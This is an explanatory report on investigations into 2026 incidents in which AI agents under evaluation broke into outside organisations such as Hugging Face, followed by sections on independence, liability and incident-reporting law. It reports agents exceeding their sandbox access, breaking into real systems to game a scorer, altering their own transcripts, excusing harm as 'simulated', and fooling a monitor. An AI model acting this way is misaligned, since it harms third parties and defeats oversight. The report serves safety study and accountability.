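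The investigators had little time to check these tags, and the categories are hard to separate. An agent might have wanted another agent's run for the solution it contained, or to learn how the scorer had judged a solution. Many agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then helped direct the attack, hoped that old logs might contain something new and wrote that it could "help broader ecosystem". Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

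The two accounts may also describe different stages. The search for Hugging Face credentials began after an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark and thought it might be useful. The tags describe agents that joined two days later, when those on the board already had a way to produce flags and had become preoccupied with the scorer. The first agents may have gone to Hugging Face hoping to find solutions, and most of the others may have joined because they were curious about the scorer.

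Neither side tested its explanation by changing the supposed motive. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. Their conclusion about motive therefore shares some of the weakness of Anthropic's July claim about belief, although it rests on many more agents. A proper test would restart agents shortly before they joined the attack and tell some that the scorer checked only the flag, others that Hugging Face held no solutions, and the rest something irrelevant. If the message about the scorer reduced attacks the most, that would support Wijk and colleagues' explanation. Researchers could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it made up only about 5 per cent of the agents involved, so the result might not apply to the research model.

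The dispute affects which repairs would work. Removing solutions from the internet would have done little to stop agents that already had their flags. Telling them that the scorer checked only the flags might have spared Hugging Face, but many would then have submitted flags they hadn't earned, and OpenAI would have overestimated its models' skill. A scorer that reliably rejected unearned flags would have protected the result, but the agents might have kept trying. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible applies to both motives.

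### Causes in training

Identifying an agent's motive doesn't explain where the motive came from. OpenAI found examples of rewarded cheating in training. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had far more power over the computer than intended, used this to change the time, and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during training, which fits the theory that training taught the model to break boundaries, but this alone can't show that these rewards caused the July attack.

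An experiment by Anthropic makes the theory more plausible. The company built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the break-ins easy, so that it would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight standard Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour in one model, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happened in OpenAI's.

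Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder examples appeared in about 3.4 per cent of training runs early in training and 2.0 per cent late, so training didn't seem to be encouraging them. These figures cover only what the model wrote down, and Google's accidental experiment showed that written signs of a problem can become rarer while the problem grows. Anthropic doesn't report a penalty like the one in Google's experiment, so the decline may well be real.

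A rarer pattern looks more relevant. In about one in 4,000 of its training runs, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by writing that the situation was simulated. In one run, it paid with a colleague's card, writing that it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right, and the same guess would usually have been correct because most of its training took place in simulations. But the model also learned, or at least failed to unlearn, that harm was acceptable in a simulation, and nobody can rely on it to notice when it is no longer in one.

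Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked instead of forcing its way past the block. Staff worried that these exercises made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

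The two versions also differed in that training for the released one penalised unnecessary questions to the user, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the exercises. Anthropic later ran a cleaner comparison. It took a copy of the model from the same point midway through training and trained it with a wider set of alignment exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 at the starting point. The test used only 12 scenarios and an AI grader, but it supports Anthropic's view that the exercises would have helped.

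This part of the assessment gives readers what they need to judge a decision: the options, the evidence at the time, the reason for the choice and what Anthropic learned afterwards. The decision would be easier to judge if Anthropic also gave the size of the drop in alignment scores before release, which it describes only as "small" and within the normal variation between training runs.

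## Records, access and independence

Anthropic could run these experiments because it had kept the transcripts and still had the models. Outside investigators have neither unless the company provides them. How far readers can trust an outside investigation therefore depends on the state of the records and the terms on which the company shared them.

### What to keep

Ezell and colleagues, whose scheme sorts the causes of agent incidents, also recommend what developers and deployers should keep for investigators:

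- activity logs, which cover the agent's instructions, the other text it received, its reasoning, its actions and their results;
- system documents, which describe the model's version and training, its standing instructions and the harness;
- tool information, such as what each tool could do, which permissions it had and whether it had known faults.

Investigators need transcripts, service settings and training records to explain even one step of the July incident. A transcript can show that an agent found another agent's note in the package service. The service's settings show how agents could pass notes to each other, and training records may explain why the agent went looking.

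Companies should also keep the alerts, messages and approvals of the people involved. OpenAI's decision of June 27 is hard to judge because some of these are missing. Companies should keep the model as evidence too, because nobody can resample a model that no longer exists. OpenAI encrypted its research model, which keeps outsiders from accessing it but at least preserves it.

Companies sometimes discover incidents late, so they need to keep records for a long time. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it might never have known to warn the victim.

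### Gaps in the July records

Wijk and colleagues had unusually rich records of the attack on Hugging Face. Besides the 1,300 or so transcripts, OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because sandboxes had reset during the run, and some transcripts ended early. The team believed it had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity in total. With a sample of 100, chance alone could put that figure off by about six percentage points in either direction.

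The transcripts included rough start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Timing matters for establishing cause because an error of a few minutes could make it look as if an agent had acted on a message it hadn't yet read.

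Agents probably altered more than the 7 per cent of transcripts the team found, because the automatic search missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence. The investigators also looked for subtler alterations than these small tests and found none, but a successful enough alteration might leave no evidence.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained enough control of the underlying machines to make editing the board feasible. The investigators think material changes are unlikely, because agents had little reason to make them and every observed attempt failed.

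### Protecting the record from the agent

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that software teams must change their usual practice of treating logs as reliable by default. If an agent may be an adversary, investigators should treat its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and companies should protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other critical security system. Rein adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, which gives companies some time to make these changes.

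One standard protection is to store logs where agents can't reach them and to record a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The fingerprint shows whether a log changed after the company saved it, but not whether the log was accurate in the first place. Some of the July transcripts were already wrong when the harness wrote them.

To catch an error of that kind, an investigator needs a second record that the agent couldn't influence, such as the network's traffic log. The victim's records can also serve. Any action that appears in Hugging Face's log of the attack but in none of OpenAI's transcripts would suggest that the transcripts are incomplete or were altered.

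### Searching 481 million transcripts

An incomplete search can hide an incident as effectively as incomplete logs. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, relying on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and that the fourth incident was in that set.

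Staff noticed the omission while gathering transcripts for METR. The prospect of outside review therefore improved the record before METR published anything, probably because a company that has to hand over "all the relevant runs" must first work out which runs those are.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

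Finding the four known incidents is a useful but weak test of the search. A search that catches only 80 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), and one that catches half would do so about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. An earlier Claude monitor had accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated, so a reviewer from the same family of models could make the same mistake in an undiscovered case.

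Anthropic could test the search more thoroughly by planting invented incidents of several kinds among the real transcripts. If the search found all 100 of 100 planted cases, it would probably miss fewer than 3 per cent of similar incidents. A postmortem that reports "we found no other cases" should include such a figure, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there were no other cases or the search missed them.

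### AI systems as analysts

The outside team had six days to review the 1,300 July transcripts. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read.

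Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing many others. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues tried to spot-check the work, but individual messages made little sense without their context, and the agents' reports were often hard to follow and buried the most important findings. They acknowledge that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

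The investigators describe errors that they caught late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two collections of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain, and they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the analyst, might also mislead the team, which is more troubling. It had taken part in the attack itself, and reading hundreds of transcripts about agents helping one another might encourage it to cover for them. The team saw no sign that it had lied but wasn't confident they would have noticed. Critics argued that this method would fail completely with models that were actually conspiring, and that is hard to dispute. The team replied, correctly, that nobody could have done the work in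 the time available without AI.

The criticism is stronger against the choice of model than against the use of AI. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, and the investigators could read the transcripts themselves where the two models disagreed. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could avoid this problem by running an openly downloadable model on its own machines. Hugging Face used such a model in its own investigation.

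Readers also need to know which findings a person has checked. An investigator may have read the passage behind "An agent left this message", whereas "60 per cent of messages concerned the attack" comes from a model that sorted tens of thousands of messages. If a postmortem gives only the numbers, they all look equally reliable. The outside report handles this fairly well, giving the methods behind many of its numbers.

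### A benchmark from transport

An investigation's independence depends on who pays for it, who chooses the questions, what the investigators can see and who controls what they publish. An investigation can be more independent in some of these respects than in others, so readers learn little from the word "independent" alone.

The usual benchmark is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress funds the board and in the 1970s separated it from the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it sometimes has to criticise. The board decides which questions to pursue, can take possession of wreckage and flight recorders, and can compel people to hand over documents and testify. It publishes its own report along with much of the factual evidence.

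Yet the board depends heavily on the companies it investigates. It has only about 400 staff, and nobody knows an aircraft better than the firm that built it. Under what it calls the party system, the board invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others to supply technical experts, who help to collect and interpret the facts. It bars their lawyers and insurers. The parties can submit their own conclusions, but they don't write the analysis or decide the probable cause. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that reviewed the system in the late 1990s, warned that it creates conflicts of interest, because the same companies may face large lawsuits over the accident. (The law limits the use of the board's own conclusions in court.)

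The board can also remove a party. In 2018, it was investigating a fatal crash in California involving a Tesla that was using the company's driver-assistance system. Tesla published its own claims about the cause during the investigation, and the board ended its role as a party. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. The board finished the investigation without Tesla as a party and published its findings in 2020. By contrast, if OpenAI had had a similar dispute with METR in August, that investigation would probably have ended.

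| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress pays | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Scope | The board chooses its questions | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates |
| Access | The board can compel evidence and testimony | Six days on site, data on request, no use of the main model |
| Publication | The board publishes its own report | OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public |

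### Money

METR doesn't take payment from the companies it assesses and took none here, but it did use free credits for the AI analysis. The credits are unlikely to have made the report more favourable, because they were useful only for doing the work and were small compared with METR's other funding. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, about 180 times the value of the credits.

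The team depended on OpenAI more for speed than for money. OpenAI first let it process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. It also gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters against hacking, which had been interfering with their analysis. These decisions were generous, and the report would have been much thinner without them, but they also meant that the company under investigation controlled how fast its investigators could work. METR also uses access and tokens from several AI companies for its other research, so a quarrel could harm more than this one investigation.

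### Scope

OpenAI defined the period as June 26 to July 13. The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed.

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. It was a fair question, and the answer was yes. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. But the question also draws attention to a test that outsiders wrote, and none of the other six was about why OpenAI's staff had let the evaluations continue.

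The agreement excluded from the investigation the agents' behaviour in training since May, the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. Critics objected that an investigation limited to one week of a longer episode couldn't show whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. In the investigators' defence, six days were barely enough for the questions they had. A narrow investigation can still be good, but here the company had set the limits of an investigation into its own conduct.

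The scope also affects how readers should combine the two August reports. The outside team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, but OpenAI had seen earlier versions of the team's work and drew on it. When the two reports agree, they may be repeating one analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

### Access

The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was a sensible way to find attackers but a poor way to learn how agents in general behaved, because it would mostly miss agents that saw the message board and declined to attack.

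The investigators pointed out such limits in their early private reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Wijk and colleagues write that the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise and expand the report. OpenAI deserves credit for responding to the criticism, but nothing in the original plan obliged it to offer more. If it hadn't, the public might have received the report without those revisions.

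The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data. Its most serious limit was being unable to run the research model, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Some critics suspected that the company was protecting research secrets. Restricting access to a model that had just broken into another company is also an obvious precaution, and the public evidence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

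### Control of publication

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It used this power to limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model, which would have helped readers understand where the behaviour came from.

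One valuable protection in the agreement allowed the investigators to describe its terms and say whether important information was missing. Their report opens by declaring that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked. Readers have to take their word for this, but it is more credible than the same statement from OpenAI would be, because a false declaration would badly damage METR's reputation.

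OpenAI commented on more than secrets, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that their work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

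Few investigators would admit this, and the admission is a reason to trust them. But readers still don't know where the account shifted or by how much. A list of the passages that changed, and why, would let readers correct for the changes themselves. If OpenAI wouldn't allow the list, the report could at least say whether any judgement about OpenAI's conduct became milder.

### Is "independent" the right word?

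Some critics argued that in any other industry nobody would call a report independent if its subject could edit it and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. In their view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. Most of these critics praised the investigators but objected to the terms of the investigation.

Defenders replied that the report was far better than a company account alone, and its contents support them. It described the agents' motives less favorably than OpenAI's first account had, and it detailed their attempts to tamper with evidence. A company with full control over the report would probably not have published either.

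The critics are right that OpenAI set limits on the investigation, but the report is still valuable, as its defenders argue. The investigators were unpaid and made their own judgements, so readers can put a good deal of trust in the report's account of the agents. They can't treat its lack of criticism of OpenAI's managers as a finding, because the investigators had agreed not to examine the managers' conduct.

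### The investigation METR had asked for

On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest investigations, it suggested retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

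METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. The team got the transcripts and the interviews, but not the main model or the training data. Three of the questions in METR's proposal therefore stayed open: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

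The agreement Anthropic announced in September comes closer to the proposal. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and the company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. It covers all four break-ins, as well as transcripts from outside the incident period, which METR can use to look for a pattern. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so people who have no agreement with the company can check its analysis.

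### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team standing access instead of inviting it in after a failure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Instead, the company shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, and would exclude anyone who holds shares in the company.

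Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessors of its own.

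Embedded evaluators are useful for postmortems mainly because they are present before anything goes wrong. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have seen the alert when the on-call staff did, and could have described the decision without knowing its outcome. The main risk is that evaluators who share an office with engineers for months may adopt the engineers' assumptions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and it is too close to the company. Gyges wrote the essay in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. As evidence that METR is too close, Gyges quotes its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and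 that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to stand aside.

Social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and the NTSB also relies on people from the industry it investigates. METR could reduce the problem by barring anyone with a close friend or partner at a company from investigating it, and by publishing that rule. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but access here still depends on Anthropic's consent, even though the October terms removed Anthropic's veto over conclusions.

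### What better access has produced so far

Three reviews that METR published in the autumn allow a rough comparison of the old terms and the new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed only wording, clarifications and some methods.

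The new terms gave METR access to much more evidence, but the public saw less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

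These results conflict less than they appear to, because deeper access tends to make a report both better informed and harder to check. Reviewers who see a lot of confidential material will base their conclusions on evidence they can't publish, whereas a company has little to remove from a report if its reviewers saw little confidential material.

METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers can learn something from this disagreement even without seeing the evidence, because a captured reviewer would have been unlikely to publish it.

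Drawing on experience as one of the three investigators at OpenAI, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that disagreement about conclusions is still a poor substitute for evidence. Auditors can certify a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what accounts should contain. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI has no settled methods yet, so an auditor has little to verify, and that the field can't develop standards if it relies on private judgement. Incident investigators can apply this argument by publishing transcripts and experiments wherever possible, so that other researchers can find the mistakes.

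Companies have some reason to be cautious, because every outsider with access to secrets is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a reason to let investigators work on the company's premises, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did, but a much weaker reason to limit which questions they may ask.

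METR's report on the Anthropic break-ins will be the best test so far of whether longer, broader access leads to a fuller public account. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in November. A list of METR publications through November 5 doesn't include the report, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that METR hadn't published by then. Until METR reports, the most detailed explanation of why those models attacked real companies comes from Anthropic, which built them.

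## Liability, duties to report and shared learning

Anyone suing an AI company can use its postmortem as evidence. Suppose OpenAI had written that its staff should have stopped the evaluation on June 27. Engineers at other companies could have learned from that sentence, but a lawyer for someone harmed by the break-in could also have read it to a jury, because American courts generally let one side use the other's own statements. OpenAI actually wrote that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which is less useful to both.

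American law protects a company's repairs better than its explanations. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, people suing over an accident can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent. Without this rule, a company might leave a hazard in place to avoid creating evidence against itself. But several federal appeals courts have held that the rule doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repair. OpenAI therefore probably takes less legal risk by announcing new rules for approving restarts than by explaining why it approved the one on July 7. Any company in this position has a reason to publish more about its fixes than about its decisions, though that doesn't prove OpenAI acted for this reason.

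Shielding every postmortem from lawsuits would remove the conflict, but at the victims' expense. Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in, replace its credentials and repair its systems. If it couldn't recover those costs, OpenAI would have less reason to prevent the next break-in.

### The safety board's rule

Congress compromised on transport accidents by keeping investigators' conclusions out of court but letting the facts in. A federal statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The board's regulations apply the ban to reports that contain its findings and its view of the probable cause. Courts can still use its separate factual reports, and its staff can testify about what they found but not about who was at fault.

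A family suing an airline can therefore use the flight recorder data, but has to hire its own experts to explain what the data mean. The board can write plainly about causes without deciding the lawsuit. Companies still have reason to care about its conclusions, since customers and regulators read them.

The NTSB's rule covers only the board's own reports, so a similar rule for AI agents would first require an official investigator. Under such a rule, a court could see the transcripts, alerts and staff messages, but not the investigator's explanation of them. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor the outside report by METR and Redwood Research has comparable protection.

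The rule would also be harder on some victims. If an agent damaged a small company's database, the company would need experts to search the transcripts, and even METR's team needed AI to read 1,300 of them. Keeping official conclusions out of court would be fair only if victims could get the records and afford to analyse them.

### When lawyers run the investigation

Companies can also protect an investigation by putting lawyers in charge of it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. The company may have to hand over a server log, for example, but not its lawyer's memo about the log.

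*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, describes how legal privilege affects investigations of computer break-ins. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people who work on such cases, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. Lawyers often hired the investigators, limited their direct contact with the company's staff and restricted who could see their findings. Some lawyers told investigators to leave out recommendations for better security, or not to write a report at all.

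Each of these steps makes sense as legal defence, because a document that doesn't exist can't be used in court. But engineers can't fix a weakness if nobody describes it to them, and staff who join later have no record of a briefing that was only given orally. The interviews show how lawyers work and why, but they don't measure how many later break-ins fuller reports would have prevented.

A case involving the bank Capital One shows why lawyers are so cautious. After a large data breach in 2019, the bank's lawyers brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and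 an accountant. Sharing a report widely helps people learn from it, but here it was also evidence that the report wasn't mainly for the lawyers.

Privilege can also encourage candour. An engineer may tell a lawyer things they wouldn't put in a public document, and a company that feared having to publish everything might investigate less. A company can get some of the benefits of both privilege and openness by running two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for its engineers, but it has to pay for both and may end up with conflicting accounts.

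In its technical report, OpenAI writes that its response involved outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. This common arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI claimed privilege over CrowdStrike's work or that lawyers removed anything from the public account. OpenAI also writes that it engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers partly to help identify changes to its technology and procedures, so their role included improving security.

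### What companies must report

Laws that require companies to report incidents limit how much they can keep private. The main ones for advanced AI are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
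| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 |
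| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | Yearly report by a state office |

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI. The article sets no fixed deadline, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

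*Article 73* of the EU AI Act is more detailed, but applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A company can send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This matters because retraining a faulty model may fix it but make the original failure impossible to study.

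Article 73 began to apply on August 2, 2026, but it seems to have little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the same regulation, reports go to the AI Office instead of national authorities in many cases where one company made both the system and its underlying model.

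All these duties depend on how the law defines an incident. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm: death or serious injury, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The July break-in caused no known injuries. Lawyers would have to judge whether the stolen credentials and copied code count as serious harm to property.

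California's definition also requires injury or catastrophic harm in most cases. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to bring out this behaviour. Some of the July agents altered their transcripts, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the incident may meet part of the definition. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the company would be the first to judge whether this raised the risk of catastrophe, when deciding whether to report.

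The note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May would probably not have to be reported under any of these laws. It caused no harm, though it was an early sign of the behaviour that mattered in July. A law that covered every such note might produce more reports than regulators could handle, but under the present definitions they may hear of a problem only after it has harmed someone.

California can fine the largest developers up to $1 million for each failure to report, but outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply because the state exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Readers can't look up, for example, whether OpenAI filed a report about what happened in July. Secrecy lets a company tell a regulator about an unrepaired weakness without telling attackers, and the company may write more openly if the report isn't public. But other developers learn nothing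 from a report they can't read, and a yearly summary may reach them months too late.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

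On September 1, the EU announced requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

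The AI Act exempts research, so whether it covers the incidents is in dispute. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law applies to that. The exemption looks strongest for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Supporters of the investigations can see them as ordinary accountability. The organisations the agents attacked never agreed to take part in a test, and the companies wrote little in their own accounts about the managers who let the tests run. METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it, whereas a regulator can demand answers and fine a company that refuses or misleads it.

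The investigations can also seem to punish disclosure, which would discourage other companies from searching their own records as Anthropic did. This objection is weaker in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might have identified OpenAI without its help.

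Suppose a company expects to pay €10 million if it discloses an incident, and sees a 10 per cent chance that someone else will expose it if it doesn't. If it cares only about money, it will stay silent unless exposure would cost more than €100 million. It may save even more by not looking for incidents, because nobody can accuse it of hiding one it never found. Heavier fines for concealment therefore need to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep their transcripts.

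The Commission's choice of what to punish will affect whether companies disclose incidents more than its decision to investigate. Fining companies for concealing an incident or reporting it late would encourage disclosure. A company that reported an incident could also deserve a fine for poor risk assessment, but companies with the same weakness that kept quiet would probably escape one. The Commission could reduce this unfairness by cutting the fine for the company that came forward and by asking silent companies for evidence that they had searched for such problems. The AI Act requires national authorities to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company reported its own violation. Its article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't mention self-reporting, but it requires fines to be proportionate, which leaves room for the Commission to consider it.

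### How one disclosure led to another

Anthropic's review of its own tests is the clearest evidence that one company's public account can help another. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted a search. Anthropic identified three incidents within three days of the disclosure and notified the affected organisations on July 27.

OpenAI's first account was short, preliminary and partly wrong about the agents' motives, but it was enough to prompt Anthropic to check whether Claude had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed. Claude had, although through an open connection rather than an unknown flaw. An engineer searching a database for misconfigured test environments might therefore never have found OpenAI's case.

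This is a strong argument for publishing early. OpenAI's full technical report came out on August 26, 36 days after the first disclosure. If OpenAI had waited until then to say anything, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open connection for another five weeks.

Anthropic also used the later details to simulate the Hugging Face attack, and thanked OpenAI for publishing them. Anthropic decided to strengthen its sandboxes because of OpenAI's disclosure, even though its own models hadn't needed to break out of one. It then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to adopt new practices. They should check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task is possible, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").

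This is only one example, and Anthropic was unusually well placed to learn from OpenAI's disclosure because it ran similar tests, had kept its transcripts, and had enough staff and computing power to search them. A smaller company might read the same disclosure and have no records to check.

### What public databases leave out

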